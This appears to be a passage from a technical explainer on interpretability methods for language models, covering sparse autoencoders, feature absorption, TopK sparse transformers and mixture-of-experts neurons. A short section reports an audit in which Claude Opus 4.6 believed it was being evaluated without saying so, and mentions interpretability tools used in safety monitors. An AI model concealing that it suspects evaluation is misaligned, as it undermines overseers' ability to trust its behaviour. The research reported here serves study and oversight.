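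An example from *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows that ranking latents by their effect on the output can give a very different order from ranking them by activation strength. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured how each latent affected the score of "Sacramento" compared with "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects when ablated represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers (Bryant's team), which look like steps towards the answer. By activation strength, the Lakers latent ranked only 70th, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd.

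Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with eight of the ten ranked highest by attribution. The researchers admit that they picked a favourable example, and on some other prompts the latents with the largest effects were less revealing.

A latent's importance also depends on what the prompt asks about Bryant. When it asked for his team's biggest rival, the Lakers latent still ranked near the top, but the latents for California and Los Angeles no longer had much effect.

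More elaborate statistics on activations don't solve the problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains that ordinary text only shows how a model responds to combinations of activations that occur naturally. Ablating or boosting a latent can create a combination that never occurs naturally, and observation can't determine the result. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this, but ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering the probability of the right answer.

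They chose this example after seeing the results, but their wider tests showed the same pattern. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91% to 97% of cases where it had any effect. A linear fit to the activations was right in only 17% to 35%. This is worse than chance, probably in part because the fit used only the last token and so predicted no change for latents active only on earlier tokens.

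Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that capture patterns in the input from latents that have an understandable effect on the output. The same latent rarely scores highly on both. Steering a model by switching on latents was two to three times more effective when they excluded latents with low output scores. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) likewise argues for using gradients from the output to find influential latents. The inputs that activate a latent most strongly may therefore show what it responds to, but not whether it has much effect on the output.

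Ranking by the rise in loss avoids these problems, but the top latents can change when the SAE is retrained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs several times on the same data from GPT-2 and ranked the latents by how much the loss rose when they ablated each one. If the ranking reflected the model, the top latents should reappear in every run, but an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

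A few components of the residual stream take enormous values on certain tokens, so a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer. One latent with direction (1, 0) and activation 10 can rebuild the vector (10, 0) exactly. Two latents with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each with an activation of about 7.1, can also rebuild it because their second components cancel. TopK doesn't favor either solution as long as K is at least 2, and each training run learns its own set of latents. Ablating the first of the two latents leaves (5, −5), which changes the second component from 0 to −5. The loss may then rise sharply even if the latent represents nothing in particular.

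Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each latent that lies outside the dominant direction. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the rise in loss, so most of the rise came from upsetting the balance between latents.

An L1 penalty discourages the second solution, because its activations add up to 14.1 instead of 10. When Delisle and Tan added one to the TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred between runs rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also worked, and 73% to 99.5% of these latents recurred in the affected models. SAEs that used ReLU and an L1 penalty from the start, as Anthropic's did in 2023 and 2024, had at least 95% recurrence in all eight models tested. With a TopK SAE, researchers should check that a latent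 recurs in a second training run before they treat a large rise in loss as evidence that it is important.

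## What sparse autoencoders leave out

One concern about SoLU was that many weak activations could together matter a great deal to a model, even though each looked negligible when people examined individual neurons. SAEs partly address this, because a latent's direction can involve any number of neurons. But some features are weak even when we add up their activations across all neurons, and the rules that keep an SAE sparse tend to remove those features.

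The model still uses whatever the SAE leaves out, because later layers read the full activation vector x rather than the SAE's reconstruction x̂. One advantage of SAEs over SoLU is that researchers can compute exactly what is missing by subtracting x̂ from x. They can then measure this reconstruction error, look for patterns in it and test how the model performs without it.

### How weak features disappear

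Suppose a feature has strength a and points at right angles to all the others. With an L1 penalty, a latent at activation f adds (a − f)² + λf to the loss, which is smallest when

f = a − λ/2

The penalty lowers each feature's activation a by λ/2, or to zero if a is below λ/2. This reduction, which researchers call shrinkage, hardly affects strong features but removes the weakest entirely.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, so the latents they keep don't shrink. JumpReLU SAEs, the subject of *Jumping Ahead* (2024), learn a threshold for each latent during training. Activations below the threshold become zero, and the rest keep their full value. The penalty depends only on the number of active latents. According to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), this separates deciding whether a feature is active from estimating its size. If each active latent adds 0.01 to the loss, a latent with activation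 a is worth activating when a² is above 0.01, so the best threshold is 0.1.

With four features present at once, the three kinds of SAE would ideally give these activations:

| Strength of the feature | L1 penalty, λ = 0.2 | TopK, K = 2 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three drop the weakest feature, which has strength 0.04 and adds only 0.0016 to the squared error. Dropping a hundred such features would add 0.16, still less than the 0.25 for dropping the single feature at 0.5. But if all hundred raise the same next token's score by the same amount per unit of strength, together they raise it as much as one such feature at strength 4. The worry about SoLU therefore also applies to sparse autoencoders, with weak features in place of weak neurons.

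TopK also makes a weak feature's visibility depend on which other features are present. The feature at 0.2 is missing from the table because two others are stronger, but it would be kept on a token where it was among the top two. This resembles the two tiers of features in SoLU models. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a way to avoid this dependence in a TopK SAE trained on GPT-4o with K = 64. After training, the researchers replaced TopK with a fixed threshold, so each latent's activation no longer depended on the others. They chose the threshold so that 64 latents were active per token on average.

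Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested for shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They kept the set of latents that an SAE activated and adjusted only the sizes of those activations to get the best reconstruction. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, the adjustment increased the activations on average, so they had been too small. In TopK SAEs, it didn't tend to increase them. The adjustment closed only part of the gap in reconstruction quality between the two types, so shrinkage can't be the whole reason TopK does better.

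Removing weak activations also makes latents easier to interpret. When Gao and colleagues described latents with an improved version of the Neuron to Graph method, the graphs for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for L1 latents, with only slightly lower precision. They believe this is because TopK latents have fewer spurious weak activations. That may well be right, but recall would also improve if some of the lost activations had been useful to the model.

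### How much prediction suffers

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream. When they replaced the stream with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the measure used in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The two figures are compatible because that measure compares the SAE with setting the whole residual stream to zero, which ruins the model. If the normal loss is 2 and the loss with a zeroed stream is 12, recovering 98.2% leaves a loss of 2.18. The increase of 0.18 is small compared with the gap of 10, but developers of large models spend enormous sums to lower the loss by that much.

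In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers takes several SAEs at once, which could degrade the model further. He also pointed out that an SAE might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. Neel Nanda replied that the point about performance seemed true, but that it is hard to convert a loss into computing power accurately.

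Larger SAEs reduce the error, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 SAEs, and it worked much better with a term that doesn't shrink as latents are added. That term is about 0.20 with 32 active latents per token and about 0.18 with 128, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average vector. The fit therefore implies that nearly a fifth of the variation in GPT-4's activations would remain unexplained however many latents the SAE had, though this extrapolates far beyond any SAE they trained. They suggest that the remainder could be noise or structure other than sparse features.

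### What the error contains

The remainder can be partly predicted from the activation vector x, so it is not pure noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from x to the SAE's error on 150,000 vectors and tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A simpler linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Large SAEs also mostly had trouble with the same tokens as small ones.

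A feature without a latent would produce this kind of predictable error. If d is its direction and no latent overlaps with it, the error contains (x · d)d, which a linear map can compute from x. The part that no linear map can predict, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, probably has another cause. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, SAEs with more latents had less linear error, as we'd expect if they were learning features that smaller SAEs miss. Their nonlinear error stayed about the same, and fell only when the SAE used more latents per token.

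Dropping weak activations is one possible source of nonlinear error. If a latent activates only above a threshold, its error grows with the feature's strength up to the threshold and then falls to zero. No linear map can reproduce that pattern. Dropped weak activations would also explain why allowing more active latents helps while adding new ones doesn't. Engels and colleagues tried a slower, more accurate way of choosing the activations, which cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. This suggests that simple encoder mistakes don't cause the nonlinear error, but dropped weak features still could, because the method used the same number of active latents as before.

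Linear and nonlinear error may be more alike than their names suggest. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each, and the one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, versus 54% for linear error. The latents of the nonlinear-error SAE were also about five percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. Both kinds of error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so researchers can't dismiss either as irrelevant to the model.

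Reconstructions from the Gemma SAEs were also about 10% shorter than the original vectors, even though these SAEs use JumpReLU. Missing features could account for this without any shrinkage. If the missing part is at right angles to the reconstruction, a 10% shortfall in length means that the missing part has 19% of the original vector's squared length.

Rare features are the clearest omission. Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs tend to need more latents to capture rarer concepts. If that relationship holds at larger sizes, capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take an SAE with roughly a billion working latents, about 80 times as many as their largest SAE had. Missing that concept would barely affect the reconstruction error or the average loss.

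### A latent that misses "short"

Even when an SAE has a latent for a feature, the latent may not activate where the feature is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using spelling, because anyone can check which letter a word starts with. They prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of words and examined SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 2.

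One SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. It activated on most of them but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. Instead, a second latent activated, one that responded to forms of "short". Its direction had a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main latent's. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong, so it added about as much of the S direction to the residual stream as the main latent would have.

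Chanin and colleagues checked that the model relies on this component. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S over other letters far more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the S component from the latent's direction, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general feature.

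The sparsity penalty favours latents that combine features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles. Representing both with separate latents takes an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2, while a single latent along their sum needs only 1.41. If the penalty instead counts active latents, combining the two reduces the count from two to one. The combined latent introduces no error, because the word "short" always starts with S.

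Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from four features at right angles to each other, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered each one perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped activating on examples containing both, and the rare feature's latent represented both features.

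Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones and smaller sets trained for the study with L1 penalties and with TopK. It was more common in sparser SAEs and in those with more latents, so larger SAEs miss fewer features but have more absorption. The reported rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest.

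Absorption differs from the problem with weak activations because the absorbing latent is strongly active. The spelling feature is still easy to miss because anyone reading that latent's top examples would label it a latent for the word "short". The general latent's top examples don't show its gaps either. These gaps are harmless for spelling, but a latent for deception could similarly miss particular kinds of deception, and someone using it to detect deception would have no warning of this.

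One possible remedy is to decompose the latents again. Chanin and colleagues point to work by Bussmann and others, who trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

### Latents from a model that has learned nothing

Besides missing features, SAEs could produce latents that reflect little of what the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with TopK SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the latent was really active on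 those tokens.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, and its scores fell to near chance. The trained and random models often had similar results on other common measures too, such as reconstruction quality.

This seems less strange given that a random network gives each word a consistent pattern of activations. Because most words are also rare, an SAE can learn latents for individual words, which are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, but not the random ones, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as we would expect if the later layers of a trained model represent more abstract properties.

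Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and shuffled weights in their one-layer model, which is consistent with the larger gap that Heap and colleagues saw in their smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess by Karvonen and others, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. SAEs on trained models may therefore still find something real, but the study by Heap and colleagues shows that a good average score for explanations is weak evidence of learned features, and that abstract latents deserve more trust than latents for single words.

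Another check is to train the SAE again and compare the latents. Barez and colleagues list instability between training runs among the known failures of SAEs, and many of Delisle and Tan's TopK latents for GPT-2 had no match in a second run. An unmatched latent may still represent a real feature, because two runs may find different subsets of the real features or divide the same feature differently. In that case, neither run provides a complete list of features, and failing to find a latent for some feature is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

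### Probes and practical tasks

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can train a linear probe, a classifier that uses the whole activation vector, including information the SAE leaves in its error. On the first-letter task, no Gemma Scope SAE had latents that performed as well as such a probe. The sparsest SAEs tended to have latents that were usually right when active but missed many words, while the least sparse tended to have latents that missed fewer words but were wrong more often. The probe had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples and the SAEs didn't.

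SAEs do better when compared with single components of the model. Gao and colleagues used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and, for each task, looked for the single unit that best predicted the answer. In GPT-2, the best SAE latents did substantially better than the best components of the residual stream.

SAE latents can also help to remove a concept from a model. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make models fail at recognising one category, such as one type of news story, without affecting the others. The simplest method set every unit strongly associated with the category to zero. It worked better with SAE latents than with the model's own components in only 19 of 40 comparisons. A more careful method reduced each unit's activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the unwanted category, so a probability of 0.25 reduced the activation by a quarter. With this method,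 SAEs did better in 38 of 40 comparisons. So the latents separate concepts better than the model's components do, but many still respond to several concepts, and switching one off completely also harms the recognition of other categories.

The main argument for SAEs is that they can find things nobody thought to look for. A probe for deception requires examples of deception, but researchers found the "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o without starting from labelled examples of it. An SAE can be useful for this even if it misses most features, as long as researchers use other methods to confirm what it finds. In his reply to Bushnaq, Nanda similarly guessed that SAEs could be a useful tool despite their poor reconstructions. A June 2026 contribution to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* introduced a new SAE variant and called SAEs "a valuable tool".

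### A complete account

Finding some unexpected features is a much smaller goal than explaining a whole model, and the field's two best-known teams have moved away from the larger goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. The team had already published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks.

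Anthropic's team, which developed both SoLU and the SAEs for Claude, described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but it now prioritizes research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that AI systems have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators need to know why.

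The team also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and had more success translating activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in some of the monitors it runs on its models, though Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

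## Models trained to use only a few neurons at a time

SoLU shrinks weak activations but doesn't remove them, so a LayerNorm can make them large again. A TopK rule keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. TopK SAEs use this rule to reconstruct a model's activations, but whatever the reconstruction omits can still affect the model. If the model's own MLP layers use a TopK rule, later layers receive from them only what the few active neurons add. A feature also can't be spread across a hundred weakly active neurons when only eight can be active at once.

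### How sharing a neuron can lower the loss

Before they turned to sparse autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues trained models with a layer in which only one neuron was active at a time. Such a layer can't use superposition, which relies on combinations of active neurons. They still found polysemantic neurons, and they traced these neurons to the training loss.

Their example is a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and a different token follows each one. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty. When the neuron is off, three tokens are equally likely, so the model gives each a probability of 1/3. The average loss is

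1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is on for both A and B, there are two equally likely tokens when it is on and two when it is off. The correct token always gets probability 1/2, so the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Sharing the neuron improves the predictions, even though the model can no longer tell A from B.

This is because an on/off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time. If B, C and D were equally common, a neuron for A alone would be better only if A made up more than 40% of the text, and few features in real text are that common.

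Adding neurons reduces the incentive for features to share them. With eight equally common features and four neurons, exactly one of which is on at a time, the lowest loss is again ln 2, reached when each neuron covers two features. If three neurons had one feature each, the fourth would have to cover the other five, and the loss would be 5/8 × ln 5 ≈ 1.01. With eight neurons, each feature can have its own, and the loss falls to zero. Sparse activation might therefore work better in very wide layers.

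The toy models in which important features got their own neurons used squared error, which doesn't reward sharing in the same way. In the example with four features, both versions of the neuron give a squared error of 0.5. Bricken and colleagues note that squared error can even favour monosemantic neurons for some mixes of feature importance. SAEs avoid this problem because they also use squared error, but language models are trained on the logarithm of a probability. The researchers therefore doubted that any change of architecture could make a language model fully monosemantic.

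### Wider layers with eight active neurons

Three years later, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, combined sparse activation with much wider layers. Their MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where the rows of V_in are the neurons' input weights and the columns of V_out are their output vectors. With K = 2, the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become (4, 0, 4, 0), whereas SoLU would leave the two smaller values at 0.02.

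The models have five layers and 256 numbers per token in the residual stream. Korznikov and colleagues trained them on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. They trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven widths and five limits on activity. The width M ran from 1 to 64 times the size of the residual stream, and K was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. The final losses roughly followed

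loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

According to this formula, lowering K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase. The formula is only approximate. For M = 32 and K = 8, it predicts a loss of 1.44, but the measured loss was 1.466. That error is more than half the predicted effect of lowering K.

The sparse model with M = 32 and K = 8 has about the same loss as an ordinary model with M = 4 and no limit on active neurons, so it needs eight times as many neurons for similar performance. It also has to compute the inputs of all 8,192 neurons in a layer to find the eight largest. Extra width is not always useful, because some neurons become dead, meaning they stop responding to anything. With K = 8, 22.9% of neurons were dead at M = 64, compared with 3.5% at M = 32, so the researchers chose the narrower model for their other experiments.

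To measure interpretability, they sampled 100 neurons from each model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each neuron based on the examples that activated it most. It then used only that description to sort 20 new passages by whether the neuron was active. The neuron was active in half of them, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
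| Ordinary, narrowest | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Extra width alone raised the score from 0.605 to 0.667, so most of the gain came from sparsity. This is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' argument that sparsity would not make *every* neuron monosemantic. Children's stories have a small vocabulary and simple plots, so 8,192 neurons per layer may be much closer to the number of useful features than they would be for ordinary text.

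### What the score says about weak activations

Korznikov and colleagues sampled the ten active passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired on them, so weak firing has little influence on the sample.

Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on 100 tokens about loud noises and at strength 0.5 on 900 unrelated tokens. The noise tokens account for 1,000 of its total activation of 1,450, so about seven of the ten active passages would come from them. A judge given the description "loud noises" would get those seven right, miss the other three and correctly sort the ten silent passages. The neuron would score 0.85, close to the Sparse Transformer's average of 0.866, even though nine-tenths of the tokens it fires on have nothing to do with noise. The same rule applied to the ordinary models, so the sparse neurons are still clearly easier to describe, but their high score doesn't rule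 out a lot of unexplained weak firing.

For 20 randomly chosen neurons, the researchers also published passages that activate each neuron to about half and a tenth of its maximum. They found that each neuron responds to a specific concept. One responds most strongly to the word "lesson" in phrases such as "learned a hard lesson", often near the end of a story. At a tenth of its maximum, it responds to "that" in the closely related phrase "learned that it's important to share".

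Another neuron responds most strongly to a colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". But at a tenth of its maximum activation, it responds to the first word of "It was foolish to throw the telephone away", where nothing surprising follows. The few passages at each activation level can't establish how common such cases are, but they suggest that some of the weak activations that remain under TopK aren't meaningful.

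TopK also allows a model to represent features with combinations of neurons. There are about 5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose eight neurons out of 8,192, and a model could use some of these sets for features that no neuron in the set represents alone. A test of single neurons would miss those features.

### A dozen neurons for one prediction

Sparse activation might also make it easier to trace how a model reaches a prediction. Korznikov and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", and it assigned "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability, then searched for a small group, or circuit, that could reproduce it.

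They tested each circuit in two ways. When they set every neuron outside an 11-neuron circuit to zero, "eat" kept about 95% of its original probability. When they ablated only the circuit, "eat" kept 20%. Ablating 11 random neurons left the probability almost unchanged. The circuit includes neurons for the words "for", "something" and "to", a neuron for a hungry character, and later neurons that promote "eat". Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely.

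The researchers repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, a circuit of at most 50 neurons preserved at least 95% of the probability, and the median size was 12 neurons. On every prompt, the model gave one next word a probability above 0.8, so predictions with several plausible answers might need larger circuits.

A circuit can be enough to produce a prediction without being necessary for it. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to keep 96% of the probability of "mirror". But ablating those three left about 90% of it, because other neurons supported the same word. Ablation alone would make the three neurons seem nearly unimportant. The Sparse Transformer limits how many neurons share a feature on one token, but it doesn't prevent different neurons from supporting the same prediction.

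### Testing sparse autoencoders on known neurons

The output of each MLP layer in this model is exactly a sum of at most eight known output vectors. This makes it possible to test whether an SAE finds the vectors that the layer adds. Ordinary models don't allow this test because nobody knows the right answer for them.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the middle layer's output, with 8,192 latents and K = 8 to match the layer itself. They also trained a transcoder, which has the same parts as an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its *input*. For each neuron, they found the latent whose direction was most similar to the neuron's output vector, then averaged these similarities.

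| Method | Average cosine similarity | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.709 | 0.01 |
| SAE | 0.465 | 0.038 |

A similarity of 1 would mean perfect recovery. The best match among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.24, so the SAE did better than chance. But its best matches were still about 62 degrees from the real vectors on average, even though it reconstructed the layer's output with an error of less than 4%. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an SAE's latents are the parts a model uses.

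The SAE could in principle have found the exact vectors, since it had enough latents and the outputs had exactly the structure it assumes. The researchers suggest that an SAE can use any directions that make the output easy to reconstruct. A transcoder must also compute from the input when each direction should be active, which rules out many of the wrong directions that an SAE could use.

The transcoder's design resembles that of the MLP layer it imitates, which may have helped it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by changing K to 4 or 16 and by trying two other sparsity rules. The transcoder did better in every test, and the SAE's similarity never exceeded 0.469. But all these versions still used one set of input weights and one set of output vectors, as the MLP layer does, so the tests don't rule out a smaller advantage from the similar design. Even the transcoder's latents were about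 45 degrees from the real vectors on average. Both methods seem to miss or mix many of the layer's neurons, even in a model built to suit these methods.

### Squeezing the sparse layer into fewer neurons

The same layer can show what happens to clean neurons when fewer neurons are available. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP layer, with 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could be active at once, to reproduce the sparse layer's outputs. The ordinary layer did so fairly well, with a normalised error of 0.078.

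They then measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when a given sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each sparse neuron. In the other direction, each dense neuron drew 80% of its associations from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined four unrelated functions:

| Word that activates the sparse neuron | Tokens it promotes |
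|---|---|
| "own" | Body parts |
| "they" | Verbs |
| "together" | "again" and "in" |
| "upon" | Expressions of time |

So a feature that had one neuron in the sparse layer became a pattern over roughly 20 neurons, each of which also helped represent many other features. The weights support this account. Each dense neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of its sparse neurons' weights. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs.

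The figure of 150 is probably too high. Up to eight sparse neurons are active on each token, and the measure associates a dense neuron's activity with all of them. Some of the 150 may be counted only because they tend to be active at the same time as the neurons that the dense neuron represents.

Sparse neurons that were often active together also had more similar patterns in the dense layer than those that rarely were, the opposite of what the toy models would suggest. The same problem affects this finding, because in this experiment two sparse neurons that are usually active together would have similar patterns even if the dense layer kept them completely separate. Activating the sparse neurons one at a time would be a better test.

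### Does it work in larger models?

Korznikov and colleagues warn that their model is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much world knowledge. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues had already tried a related design on a larger scale in *TopK Language Models* (2025), with up to 24 layers and 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They applied TopK to the vector that each layer passes on, rather than the hidden neurons of its MLP, and kept 64 of up to 2,048 components. They did not limit the last two layers, and they introduced the sparsity gradually during the first fifth of training.

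Components of these vectors became more selective. Takahashi and colleagues measured how widely a component's activity was spread over the vocabulary, with lower scores meaning fewer tokens. The early layers of the ordinary model scored about 9.4, and the sparse layers scored between 6 and 7. A low score doesn't establish that a component is monosemantic, because the few tokens it responds to may be unrelated.

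Performance also dropped more than it did with the children's stories. In the largest model, sparsity raised perplexity from 9.33 to 11.63, which is worse than the 11.22 of an ordinary model with only eight layers. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64% to 33%. These results don't support Takahashi and colleagues' conclusion that the sparse models perform comparably to ordinary ones. However, they didn't widen the layers enough to compensate for the sparsity, so the experiment doesn't test the trade-off that Korznikov and colleagues propose.

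Barez and colleagues suspect that limits on activations within a layer may not remove the incentive for superposition. They discuss an alternative that sets most of a model's *weights* to zero, so that each neuron takes input from only a few others. This produces more monosemantic neurons and smaller circuits, but training takes much more compute, and nobody has yet kept the benefits in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

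### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest language models use only some of their neurons on each token to save computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, with 768 neurons each, and uses eight experts for each token. The 6,144 neurons in those experts can all be active at once, compared with only eight neurons in the Sparse Transformer.

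Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found that toy models with more experts had less superposition but somewhat higher loss. Less superposition doesn't by itself align features with neurons. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for a similar effect in real models. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six ordinary ones, using the same kind of k-sparse probe that Gurnee and colleagues had used on Pythia. They probed for 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of LaTeX documents and code, and simple properties of tokens, such as containing a digit.

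The mixture-of-experts models did better in nearly every comparison, and the gap was largest when the probe could use only one neuron. In those models, a probe using one neuron often did almost as well as one using 64. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat the ordinary OLMo-7B, which uses 7 billion. The models that used the smallest share of their experts had the best scores. For example, Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

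Herbst and colleagues attribute this to the router, which sends each expert a limited range of related tokens, so the expert has fewer features to represent and less need to make them share neurons. That is plausible, but the method favours mixture-of-experts models. The researchers tested every expert in every layer and kept the best one for each concept. This gave them 1,024 experts and about a million neurons to choose from in OLMoE, compared with 32 MLP layers and about 350,000 neurons in OLMo-7B. Choosing the best of more candidates tends to give a higher score even if the typical neuron is no cleaner.

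The tests of individual experts were also small. Each concept had 5,000 sample tokens, but Herbst and colleagues used only those the router had sent to the expert. An OLMoE expert receives one token in eight on average, which would leave about 150 for the final test. The best score from 1,024 tests of this size could be partly luck. Luck might also contribute to the trend with sparser routing, since Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts and Mixtral has only 256. The router may also have partly sorted the tokens before the probe was applied. The results do show that these models contain very good single-neuron detectors for many simple concepts, but not how polysemantic a typical neuron is.

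Herbst and colleagues next tried to describe whole experts. One language model labelled each expert from 20 passages in which the expert's output was especially large, and another used the label to recognise new passages of this kind. Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8. The labels included closing brackets in LaTeX and completing the names of chemicals, so Herbst and colleagues see experts as specialists in narrow tasks.

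One of the labels failed because its top examples were unrepresentative, which is a familiar problem. In 11 of the 20 passages for this expert, it was most active on the "i" of "i.e.", so the label described it as completing common abbreviations. But the expert also helped to complete "Answers", "jungle", file paths and web addresses, and the label matched only 30% of the new passages in which it was active. Even the successful labels describe only passages where an expert has a large effect, so they could miss its weaker effects.

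By contrast, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, regard individual experts as polysemantic and study the sequence of experts that a token passes through. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they recorded the router's first-choice expert in each of nine middle layers for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with the same path often had related meanings. The tokens on one path included "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids.

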